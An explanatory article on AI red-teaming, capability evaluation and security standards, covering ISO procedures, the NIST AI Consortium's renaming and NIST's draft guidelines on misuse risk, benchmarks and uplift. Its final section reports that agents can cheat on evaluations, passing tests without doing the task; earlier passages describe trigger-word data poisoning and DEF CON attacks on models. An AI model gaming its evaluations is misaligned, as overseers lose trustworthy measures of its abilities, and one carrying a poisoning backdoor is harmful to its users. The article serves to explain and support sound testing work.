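# Government-led standards for AI red-teaming, capability evaluation and cybersecurity

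## What AI testing and security standards are and who writes them

AI testing and security standards are written rules for finding the faults of an AI system, measuring what it can do and protecting it from attackers. Government agencies, standards organisations and AI companies write many of them jointly. Most are voluntary, and as of December 2026 several exist only as drafts. The important facts about each standard are therefore what it specifies, how it has been tried out and by whom, who uses it, and whether they are required to.

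The word "standard" causes some trouble here, because people apply it to several kinds of document with very different legal force.

### Laws, standards, guidelines and codes of practice

A standard in the strict sense, as defined by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is a document that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, and that a recognised body has approved after reaching consensus. Unlike a law, which a regulator or court can enforce, a standard is not binding by itself. *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a slide deck from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contrasts these standards with the voluntary guidelines that NIST and other agencies regularly produce.

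A guideline is advice from an agency. NIST drafts its guidelines, asks the public for comments and then settles the text without a vote by any outside body. For example, NIST published the initial draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments through 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US federal government's official term for AI since autumn 2026. "Uplift" means how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it.

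A code of practice is a list of measures or commitments that a government publishes or brokers and that companies may choose to follow. The United Kingdom has one for the cybersecurity of AI. The European Union has one for the makers of general-purpose models, who can use it to show that they meet duties under EU law. Makers that don't sign the EU code must still meet those duties.

Voluntary documents become binding when a law, regulation or contract requires compliance with them. In the United States, the main rule on this is Office of Management and Budget Circular A-119, *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, last revised in 2016. It requires federal agencies to use consensus standards in their regulations and purchases instead of standards the government has written for itself, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that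 uses a government-only standard instead must report its reasons. A software firm with federal customers can therefore be required by contract to follow a document that remains voluntary for its competitors.

Circular A-119 also sets conditions for a consensus body. The body's process must be open to interested parties and balanced so that no single interest dominates, and it must include due process and a way to appeal. The body decides by "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity". Allowing anyone to comment on a NIST guideline does not make it a consensus standard, because NIST alone decides what goes in.

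The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a special status. In the EU, anyone who follows a "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply with the law it supports.

A document's wording doesn't reliably show whether anyone has to follow it. *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, a blog post by HackerOne, a company that sells security testing, describes the European standard EN 304 223 as requiring security tests of AI systems before release. That requirement applies to anyone who claims to meet the standard, but nobody has to make that claim unless a law or a customer requires it.

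### Red-teaming, capability evaluation and two senses of security

Red-teaming is a test in which people or programs deliberately try to make an AI system fail or cause harm. The name comes from Cold War military simulations, in which the red team played the enemy, and cybersecurity firms later adopted it for staged break-ins. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces this history and gives an example from August 2023, when thousands of attendees at the hacker conference DEF CON signed up to attack eight language models. For example, they tried to get the models to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem or to reveal a fake credit card number.

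CSET had some reservations about calling the DEF CON attacks red-teaming. Almost all of them consisted of typing cleverly worded requests, which some experts consider closer to stress testing than to a real intrusion. A cybersecurity red team would also try to steal the model or tamper with it.

Official definitions of AI red-teaming differ in breadth. NIST's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines the term as a "structured testing effort" that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' cooperation. Taken literally, that would cover much ordinary testing. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, was narrower. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the order specified "adversarial methods"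 and named harmful or discriminatory outputs among the flaws to look for.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. A tester might give a model a hundred programs with known security flaws and count how many flaws it finds. A benchmark is a capability evaluation with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so that different models can take the same test. In an uplift study, another form of capability evaluation, one group of people attempts a task with the AI system, a second group attempts it without, and the researchers compare the results.

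Red-teaming and capability evaluation require different evidence. A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a claim about how capable a model is needs results from many sensibly chosen tasks and an estimate of error. Guidelines on capability evaluation therefore tend to focus on statistics, while those on red-teaming tend to focus on how to plan an exercise.

Finally, AI cybersecurity is the protection of AI systems against attackers. One threat specific to AI is data poisoning. An attacker adds doctored examples to a model's training data, and the model behaves normally until a certain trigger word appears in its input. AI systems also face more familiar threats, such as thieves copying the model or using it to reach private data it can access.

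"Security" therefore has two senses, and a document's title often doesn't show which one applies. In the first sense, the AI system is the possible target of an attack, and the remedies include access controls and checks on training data. In the second, the AI system is a possible weapon. Testers check whether a model could help somebody break into a hospital's network or make a pathogen, and if it could, the remedy may be to restrict who can use it. According to the NIST slides, the same small center was to develop best practices for securing AI and to coordinate national security tests for cyber, chemical and biological risks.

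A model's protection against theft and its ability to hack are independent, so a developer can protect a model perfectly even if it is very good at hacking. But if the protection fails, that ability becomes harder to control, because whoever steals a dangerous model can remove the restrictions its developer placed on it.

### The bodies involved

NIST is a measurement agency within the US Department of Commerce and does not regulate AI companies. It publishes guidelines, sends experts to standards committees, and coordinates the federal government's part in AI standardisation.

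Government testing institutes, a newer kind of body, examine the most advanced models, often before release, and usually need the developers' consent. The American institute is part of NIST and has had three names: the US AI Safety Institute from 2023, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), receives. At the time of the report, CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

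Governments also set up consortia with industry. When NIST (2023) invited organisations to join a consortium on AI safety, it asked them to sign a research agreement and contribute expertise, models, data or facilities. Such a group can supply knowledge and models to test, but it does not approve standards.

Formal standards organisations hold that power. ISO and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), work through national bodies, such as DIN in Germany. Their joint committee on AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* announced that more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts would attend the committee's April 2026 meeting in Singapore. Europe's own organisations are ETSI, which grew out of telecommunications and admits companies directly, and CEN and CENELEC, whose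 members are national bodies.

Governments have limited control over AI testing and security standards. According to NIST, government agencies are one set of stakeholders among many in the American standards system. When a government "leads" on a standard, it usually drafts text early, pays for experiments or brings people together, but a committee it does not control makes the final decision.

### How a formal standard comes about

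The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* contain the procedure. ISO and IEC have merged their separate rules into a single edition, in force since 5 October (ISO/IEC, 2026). The "participating members" in the table are the national bodies that have signed up to work actively in the relevant committee.

| Stage | What happens | Time and decision |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or another entitled party proposes a project | 12-week ballot, or 8 if the chair shortens it; two-thirds of participating members voting must agree, and at least four or five must supply experts |
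| Working draft | Experts in a working group write the text | No fixed period; the group works until it reaches consensus |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment on the technical content | 8 to 16 weeks for each round; the chair judges whether there is consensus |
| Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks; needs two-thirds of participating members' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
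| Final draft | National bodies vote again, on a text now closed to technical changes | 6 weeks; same thresholds |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Within 6 weeks |

Under these rules, consensus means that no important part of the interests concerned maintains its opposition on a substantial issue. The committee's leadership must hear sustained objections and try to resolve them, but nobody has a veto, and the leadership may record the objections and proceed. According to ISO's page on voting and membership, working group members act as independent experts and do not represent their countries. Countries give their positions later, through comments and votes.

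At their default lengths, the ballots and the comment round take 38 weeks in total. The whole process normally takes about three years, and much of the remaining time goes to drafting and handling comments. In a circular letter of 1 May, ISO (2026) announced stricter rules. A project must now reach the approval stage within 36 months or be cancelled automatically, though an International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. The chair may shorten the process by skipping the committee draft, and an enquiry draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. If the experts cannot resolve every technical issue in time, the committee can publish an interim document, called a Technical Specification, while work towards a full standard continues.

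The scope of an AI testing document can become outdated before the document is finished. ISO/IEC registered a project for a Technical Specification on red-teaming, TS 42119-7, on 15 April 2025, and a 36-month limit counted from that date would expire in April 2028. ISO describes a companion project on testing generative AI as covering "prompt-based text-to-text systems", which take in text and answer with text. By November 2026, the Associated Press was reporting that companies deployed many models as agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

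Part of the difficulty is that AI products work without standards. Telephone makers have to agree on a signal before their customers can call each other, so the standard comes first. A chatbot needs no such agreement, and the NIST slides list "trailing the technology" among the peculiarities of AI standards. The science is also more advanced in some areas than in others. NIST and its stakeholders judged terminology, test methods and security ready for standardisation, but thought testing datasets needed more scientific work first and explainability (giving usable reasons for a system's outputs) needed much more.

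According to NIST's page on a pilot project begun in 2025, people want AI standards quickly but also want many more kinds of expert to have a say in them, which is hard to do at the same time. To address both demands, NIST writes a "zero draft", a nearly complete text prepared with public input, and proposes it to a standards organisation. NIST released the first one, on public documentation of models and datasets, as an initial public draft in July 2026. The second, on testing and evaluation, was still an outline at the end of that month. A good zero draft could save months of writing, but the national bodies would still have to vote on the text and could change it.

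### Checking compliance

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. The maker can do this alone by issuing a declaration, or an outside body can carry out tests or inspections and grant a certificate. Accreditation is a check on whether those outside bodies are competent.

The meaning of an AI assessment depends largely on whether the assessor examined the company or the model. ISO/IEC 42001, probably the best-known AI standard, covers management systems, which are the procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. An auditor who certifies a company against it checks whether the company assesses risks, assigns responsibility and corrects its mistakes, but need not test a model. A model test produces results for one version of one system under particular conditions, and may show very little about how carefully the company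 works. Those results may lose their value with the next update, while a company's certificate can remain valid through several generations of models.

"Certified" therefore does not mean "tested and found safe". CSET warned that a red-teamed model is not necessarily safe or secure either, because companies define and carry out red-teaming so differently. A common method of assessment would help, but NIST listed conformity assessment for AI among the topics that need more scientific work or maturity before anyone can standardise them.

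## The NIST AI Consortium

NIST depends on outside organisations for much of the expertise, data and models it needs to work out how to test AI. Since February 2024 it has worked with them through a consortium of companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies. The consortium was called the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) until 29 May 2026, when NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium. Members do joint research and advise NIST on its drafts.

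### Founding and members

The US government announced its AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, at a summit on AI safety in the United Kingdom, and NIST called for consortium members the next day. Both were part of the response to the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed on 30 October. The order gave NIST many tasks, including providing benchmarks for evaluating what AI can do and environments for testing it, and NIST expected to rely heavily on industry to complete them.

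NIST had run consortia before, mostly in biology. In *A USAISI Workshop*, slides for prospective members, Tabassi and Taylor pointed to four. One, Genome in a Bottle, produces thoroughly checked human genomes that laboratories can use as benchmarks. These consortia work on "pre-competitive" problems, which many companies share and none gains much by solving alone. Measurement is a typical case, since a test is more useful to everybody if competitors use the same one.

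More than 600 organisations had sent letters of interest by the 15 January 2024 deadline, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*. NIST picked members from the complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. On 8 February, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium, which NIST said had more than 200 members. In later documents, NIST usually gives the figure as "more than 280".

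NIST's (2024) list of founding members included the large AI developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and small organisations that specialise in testing models for dangerous abilities, such as METR and Apollo Research. It also included banks, dozens of universities, the technology departments of California and Kansas, the National Fair Housing Alliance, the New York Public Library and the tractor maker Deere & Company.

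The list had shrunk to about 190 entries when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026. NIST gives no reason for the drop, but part of it may be because existing members had to sign an amended agreement in 2026 and some may not have done so yet. The large developers are all still listed. Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Elon Musk's xAI are on the new list but were not on the first one. Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models), Stanford, the State of California and the Electronic Privacy Information Center are no longer listed.

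### What members sign, give and get

Each member signs the same cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner work on a project together. US law lets the laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not money. NIST can offer a different agreement to bodies that are not legally allowed to sign a CRADA.

Besides expertise, models and data, members can contribute products, computing infrastructure or space for workshops and visiting researchers. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, limit membership to organisations, so independent researchers cannot join. The agreement must name every employee who takes part, including anyone who helps informally. Foreign organisations may apply, and NIST vets all applicants.

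In return, members work with NIST's scientists and each other. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, tells companies that joining brings early access to NIST's zero drafts and a chance to shape how evaluation requirements are written. Membership does not bring NIST's endorsement, and NIST does not evaluate commercial products through the consortium or promise to use what a member offers.

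The 2026 amendment also restricts what members can say publicly about the consortium. NIST supplies a short statement describing the collaboration, and according to the FAQs, "Any further public statements should not be made." Members may repost NIST's own announcements, and NIST asks them to submit drafts of opinion articles for its staff to review and clear. There is a good reason for some of these limits, since a company could otherwise advertise its chatbot as approved by NIST. But members also have to go through NIST before publishing criticism of the consortium.

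### What the consortium produced before 2026

At the November 2023 workshop NIST proposed four working groups: generative AI, synthetic content, evaluating AI capabilities, and society and technology. A year later the consortium was working in five areas, and the broad social group was no longer one of them:

- generative AI risk management, which deals with the risks of systems that produce text, images and other content;
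- synthetic content, which covers ways to authenticate, detect and label material made by AI, including deepfakes;
- evaluations;
- red-teaming;
- model safety and security.

Members first met in person on 7 December 2024, at the University of Maryland. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* describes three pieces of work they presented there.

The first was a voluntary template for organisations to report how they manage the risks of generative AI. It accompanies NIST's Generative AI Profile, a guideline that applies the agency's general AI Risk Management Framework to generative systems. A common template would let readers compare the accounts of companies that choose to complete it.

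The second concerned how to evaluate whether a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) could help someone cause harm with chemistry or biology. Members reported on three parts of the problem: assessing the model's capabilities, modelling the threat, and designing the evaluation. These parts depend on each other. For example, testers can infer little about danger from a model's high score on a biology exam until they know which steps hold back a would-be attacker and whether the exam covers them.

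The third piece of work covered safeguards against deliberate misuse, particularly for models that developers run as a service. These developers can monitor requests and block some of them, which they cannot do when people download a model and run it on their own computers. Members presented the difficulties and possible next steps.

NIST's announcement lists these topics without giving the findings, so it is hard to judge from it whether the biology work changed how anyone tests a model. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, a news report of May 2026, complained that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is a little too harsh, since NIST had published the goals in 2023 and a summary of the Maryland meeting, but the complaint is fair about accomplishments.

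Several better-known documents from the same period are NIST's work, not the consortium's. On 26 July 2024, NIST released a draft guideline, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which covers risks such as models helping with weapons or cyberattacks. NIST issued it in its own name and credited support from the Generative AI Public Working Group, which it set up in June 2023, before the consortium existed. The Generative AI Profile behind the reporting template is also a NIST publication.

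It is harder to say whether the zero drafts count as the consortium's work. Consortium members contribute to them, but NIST describes the finished drafts as ultimately its own proposals. In slides from 2026, NIST listed the consortium as one of four sources of input, along with emailed comments, listening sessions run by outside organisations and a working group on AI standards coordination. The consortium may therefore have influenced more text than carries its name, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

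### From "AI safety" to "super intelligence"

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls the Biden administration's AI policies "overreaching and harmful". Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (text reproduced by CustomsMobile).

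The consortium's parent institute changed next. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI and received a new mandate. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that standards would no longer hold innovators back in this way. The statement gave the center six jobs:

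- develop guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks, concentrating on "demonstrable" ones such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons;
- compare the capabilities of American and adversaries' systems and follow the adoption of foreign AI;
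- look for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- coordinate evaluations with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad, resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and seeking US dominance of international AI standards.

The center therefore still tests for some of the most serious dangers. The change is clearest in its international work, where Commerce told it to oppose some foreign rules as well as help write standards.

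In July 2025 the administration published America's AI Action Plan, which recommended using the consortium to develop measurement methods that would promote AI development. NIST carried this out on 29 May 2026, when it gave the consortium its present name, widened its scope and invited new members. NIST said the group would continue some of its earlier work while concentrating on measurement, innovation and adoption, including of American AI technology.

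Another change of name followed on 29 September 2026, when Trump signed the order published as The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order makes "super intelligence", or SI, the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The day after the signing, Dickey explained in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions remained unchanged for the time being.

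Trump defends the term by saying the technology is "not artificial, it's super", but AI developers typically use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that some experts find the official usage more aspirational than accurate. Some agencies were still saying AI in early December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

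NIST changed its terms quickly, and CAISI became CAISSI, but the center's mandate barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six jobs Lutnick gave the center, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of references to one of the agency's laboratories. Readers therefore can't infer how capable a system is from NIST's use of "super intelligence". The consortium is still called the NIST AI Consortium, although its call for members now asks for expertise in "Super Intelligence Metrology".

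### The old and new mandates compared

The founding notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), and its successor, NIST (2026), both contain the phrases "new measurement science" and "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics". The table compares the founding notice with the May 2026 notice and the call for members that NIST updated on 20 October 2026.

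| Subject | November 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the measurement work | To promote "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI", especially the most advanced systems | In May, to promote "the development and use of AI"; in October, "the development of super intelligence (SI)" |
| Policy behind it | Biden's executive order and the roadmap for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Trump's Executive Order 14179 and the AI Action Plan |
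| Work planned | Nine tasks, including guidance on potentially harmful capabilities, red-teaming and authenticating digital content | Six task groups; activities may change with NIST's and the government's priorities |
| Expertise wanted | 17 fields | 11 fields |
| Purpose of members' models and data | To help make AI systems safe and trustworthy | To help develop SI systems |
| Openness | The work "will be open and transparent" | The October call drops this promise and reserves the full list of activities for members |
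| How to join | Letter of interest, then a CRADA; first come, first served | The same |

NIST removed seven fields from the list of expertise: AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, red-teaming, fairness, human-AI teaming and socio-technical methods (which study a system together with the people who use it). It added one, security vulnerabilities, and kept testing, explainability, governance and the measurement of AI.

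NIST may still be doing work in the areas it dropped from its list of wanted skills. For example, an expert on security vulnerabilities may well do red-teaming. The removal of fairness and socio-technical methods is harder to explain as a change in wording, because nothing on the new list obviously replaces them.

The legal basis changed less than it appears to in the table. At the end of the 2023 notice, NIST had already cited the section on AI standards that the 2020 act added to the US Code. NIST has relied on the same statute for a consortium on AI safety and one on AI adoption.

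### The six task groups of 2026

NIST expected the renamed consortium to resume work "in earnest" in August 2026. It has given each of six groups a task.

| Task group | What it is to deliver |
|---|---|
| AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation (TEVV) Zero Draft | Tools for checking that a system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use; the group's name refers to the draft standard on this subject |
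| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | A tool kit for assessing the risks and effects of AI, for use in ARIA, a NIST testing programme |
| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | A ranked account of the gaps, obstacles and open questions in evaluation science |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Ways to reduce misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack in language models |
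| AI Documentation Cards | Standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and the tests performed on them |
| Chemical and Biological Security | Shared knowledge of new ways to measure and evaluate AI in these two fields |

BENGAL, the most specialised of the groups, partners with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and aims to let analysts use language models with confidence. An analyst who asks a model to summarise secret reports needs to know that it won't invent a detail or reveal a source to the wrong reader. The same faults matter in a hospital or a bank, so the results could be useful outside intelligence work if NIST publishes them.

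The Chemical and Biological Security group is the only one that NIST describes as a restart from the consortium's earlier period. Its members are to "share insights", and NIST has not said that they will write a guideline or a test.

Evaluations is the best covered of the five original work areas, with one group on methods and another on the TEVV draft. Red-teaming, synthetic content, generative AI risk management, and model safety and security no longer have their own groups. BENGAL's work on vulnerability to attack overlaps with red-teaming but has a narrower purpose. BENGAL, the annotation group and the chemical and biological group each cover parts of generative AI risk management and model safety and security.

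NIST may add to the six. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a short digest of the May notice, lists cybersecurity, healthcare, energy, agriculture and authenticating digital content among the consortium's focus areas, so work on synthetic content could come back. According to the digest, NIST may also form separate groups for national security research, whose members it would choose at its sole discretion.

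### Arguments for and against the consortium

NIST justifies the consortium by the breadth of its membership. At the launch it called the members the "largest collection of test and evaluation teams established to date". Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, said at the time of the Maryland meeting that it was rare to see so many companies, universities and civil society organisations working together with government. Both statements come from the agency that runs the consortium, but the membership lists support the claim about variety.

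The variety is useful because no single kind of organisation has everything a good test needs. A developer knows how its model behaves and has records of how people use it. A biosecurity laboratory knows which parts of making a pathogen are difficult, and a bank knows what a costly mistake looks like in its own business. Michael Richards of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, made a related argument in a comment to NIST, *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV* (Richards, 2025). Richards praised the zero draft process as a route to voluntary standards "grounded in industry expertise and practical implementation".

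The same expertise gives companies influence over the tests they will later take. The Cloud Security Alliance advertises that influence as a benefit of membership. A developer has an interest in a test that is cheap to run and that its models pass, and it can afford to send more people to more meetings than a civil rights group can. First-come, first-served selection does not correct this imbalance. The federal rules for consensus standards bodies require a balance of interests and a way to appeal, but the consortium is a research partnership and does not have to meet them.

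Companies' influence has limits. NIST decides what goes into its drafts, it takes advice from outside the consortium, and a standards body can rewrite a zero draft before approving it. There is no public evidence that a company has used the consortium to weaken a test, but few records of its discussions are public, so such evidence would probably be missing even if a company had done so.

Some secrecy is reasonable. Companies are unlikely to share models or data if their competitors can read the minutes, and a detailed account of how a model might help with a biological weapon could itself be dangerous. Neither reason applies to a list of meetings, a task group's goals or a summary of its conclusions, which are the kinds of record FedScoop said were missing. Since then, NIST has publicly described each group's task, but it has also dropped the promise of openness from its call for members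 and limited what members may say.

The consortium's dependence on the administration of the day is easier to document. FedScoop saw the new name and scope as part of a continuing move away from safety under Trump. NIST says the consortium's activities may change with government priorities. A new administration is entitled to redirect an agency's research, and some of the earlier work has survived. But the changes have also caused delays. In December 2024, NIST expected to start taking new applications in 2025, and it did not invite any until May 2026.

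## NIST's guidelines for measuring what models can do

Since 2024 NIST has released four voluntary documents on how to measure what AI models can do and how dangerous that makes them. The one on statistics is finished, and the other three are drafts. NIST's AI center has worked on them under three names. It wrote the drafts on misuse as the US AI Safety Institute, worked on benchmarks and statistics as CAISI, and released the draft on uplift studies as CAISSI.

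| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* | Assessing and reducing the risk that people deliberately misuse a model | Second draft, 15 January 2025; comments closed 15 March 2025 |
| NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* | Choosing, running and reporting benchmark tests | First draft, 30 January 2026; comments closed 31 March 2026 |
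| NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* | Calculating accuracy and its margin of error | Published 19 February 2026 |
| NIST SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* | Measuring how much AI improves people's performance | First draft, 24 November 2026; comments open until 22 February 2027 |

The center's list of news and updates, which NIST maintains, shows no final version of the misuse or benchmark guidelines.

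### Misuse risk and the idea of marginal risk

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) has the widest scope of the four. It covers deliberate misuse, from weapons and cyberattacks to sexual images of real people made without their consent, but not accidents. A "dual-use foundation model" is a large general-purpose model that is good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public safety. NIST took the definition from President Biden's since-revoked executive order on AI.

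NIST sets seven objectives for developers:

1. Identify potential misuse before developing the model.
2. Plan how to manage the risk, including the staff, time and safeguards this will take.
3. Protect the model from theft, if a stolen copy would be dangerous.
4. Measure the misuse risk of releasing the model.
5. Put safeguards in place before release, and decide on release according to how well they work.
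6. Monitor the model for misuse and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the organisation manages misuse risk.

Developers first predict what a planned model will be able to do, based on similar existing models. They then write "threat profiles". Each profile describes a possible attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker would have to complete, the tasks the model could help with, and the resulting harm. A criminal gang and a hostile state would need separate profiles even if both wanted the model to find software flaws, because they would use the flaws differently.

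The chain of tasks matters because a model may help with only part of it. Someone trying to make a biological weapon could get all the necessary knowledge from a model and still need materials and laboratory skill.

For each profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. NIST is interested only in the marginal risk, the additional or new risk that the model introduces:

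marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk with the tools attackers already have

Those tools include other AI models. The subtraction keeps developers from treating a model as dangerous just because it repeats information anyone can find in a library. Withholding such a model would protect nobody and deprive honest users of it.

However, the baseline can rise with each new model. Suppose 2% of would-be attackers succeed with existing tools, and a new model raises the figure to 3%. The model's marginal risk is one percentage point. After its release it counts as an existing tool, so a successor that raises the figure to 4% also adds only one point. Ten such releases would bring the success rate to 12%, even though each added only one point. NIST advises developers to update their estimates as the world becomes more or less vulnerable, which would reveal the rise. But it leaves each organisation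 to decide how much risk to tolerate, and no developer is responsible for the total.

NIST recommends that developers start measuring a model's abilities with quick, automated tests on tasks related to a potential harm. If the model clearly fails, the developer has some evidence that it lacks the dangerous ability. If it passes, or the result is unclear, the developer moves on to slower and more precise tests. NIST warns that a high score on the initial tests may suggest a threat that more realistic testing fails to confirm.

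A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. NIST tells them to maximise the model's performance by adjusting their prompts, training the model further or adding "scaffolding", software that lets the model use tools and work through a task in steps. When they interpret the result, testers have to allow for any extra effort a real attacker could make. NIST also wants developers to repeat the tests during training, after training and once the model is part of a product.

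These tests measure what a model can do, so a developer also needs red-teaming to find out whether the safeguards hold. NIST recommends giving the red team a clear goal, a measure of success and at least as much information as an attacker would have. If the team has less time or expertise than a real attacker, the developer can compensate by giving it deeper access to the model or by splitting the task into easier pieces. A red team can't build a real weapon, so it may need a harmless substitute task. The substitute must be at least as easy as the real task, because failure at a harder one wouldn't show that an attacker would fail at the real one.

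NIST's most demanding recommendation covers models that would be safe only as long as they stay confidential. It advises developing such a model only when the risk of theft is low enough, and adjusting or halting the work if that risk rises. Most of the other advice lets developers choose the practices they consider appropriate and proportionate, so two companies could follow the draft in good faith and make opposite decisions about releasing similar models.

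More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. In response, NIST added an appendix on measuring misuse risk and two long appendices that apply the guidelines to cyber risks and to chemical and biological risks. It also put more weight on marginal risk, adapted the advice to open models, which anyone can download, and described what cloud providers, app stores and others besides the developer can do.

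### Choosing, running and reporting a benchmark

Many of the cheap tests in that sequence are automated benchmarks, which software runs and grades. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement of draft AI 800-2, says that consistent practices for making these tests valid and repeatable "are only beginning to emerge". NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff who evaluate language models and agents, but also hopes to help people who only read the results, such as a manager deciding which model to buy. The draft draws on CAISI's experience testing advanced models with American companies. It has three parts, one for each stage of an evaluation.

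Evaluators define what they want to find out and then choose a benchmark that measures it. A bank that wants a chatbot to explain mortgages learns little from a test of graduate-level physics, even a well-made one.

Evaluators also need to know whether a model's training data included the test questions. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, which can include published benchmarks. The model may then reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. NIST's open questions in AI measurement include how to determine the extent of overlap between training data and tests, and whether publishing a benchmark helps or hinders later testing. Publication lets other researchers check the questions for mistakes, but makes the answers easier to collect.

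**Running.** A guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which builds on the NIST draft, divides this stage into designing a protocol, experimenting to bring out the model's full ability, writing the code, running the test and debugging it. The protocol is the set of conditions under which the model works. For agents, these include the scaffolding, the budget and the stopping conditions, according to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026). A budget might limit the text an agent can produce or the money it can spend, and a stopping condition might end each attempt after 100 steps. An agent that needs 150 steps to find a software flaw would score zero under that limit but might score full marks under a looser one.

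The right settings depend on the purpose of the test. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities should give the model ample resources, since an attacker would. A buyer learns more from testing with the budget and scaffolding that the finished product will use. To rank models, an evaluator should give each the same resources, though this is hard to do fairly because scaffolding that suits one model may hold back another.

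Grading is another source of error. Evaluators can check simple answers against a key, but they often use a second language model to judge longer ones. NIST treats the proper use of such judges as another open question. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and also 10% of wrong ones. A strong model that is right 90% of the time would score 86.5%, and a weak one that is right 40% of the time would score 44%. The measured gap would be 42.5 points instead of 50, even though the judge's error rates are the same for both models. If the judge also gave higher marks to answers in its own style, it could change the ranking.

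**Reporting.** The last stage covers analyzing and reporting the results. To repeat a test, another laboratory needs to know the prompts, the model's settings, how the data was prepared and which model, if any, graded the answers. NIST had already asked for these details in its misuse draft. Readers also need to know how uncertain the score is, which is the subject of AI 800-3.

NIST recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but accepts that they cannot be used to answer every question about a model. In January 2026 it said it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation, and the uplift draft followed in November.

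### When agents cheat

An agent may pass a test without doing the task, so debugging the test involves more than correcting mistakes in its code. CAISI published a write-up of this problem in December 2025. According to the summary in NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*, it covered how models can cheat on agent evaluations and what CAISI learned from building AI tools that search transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did.

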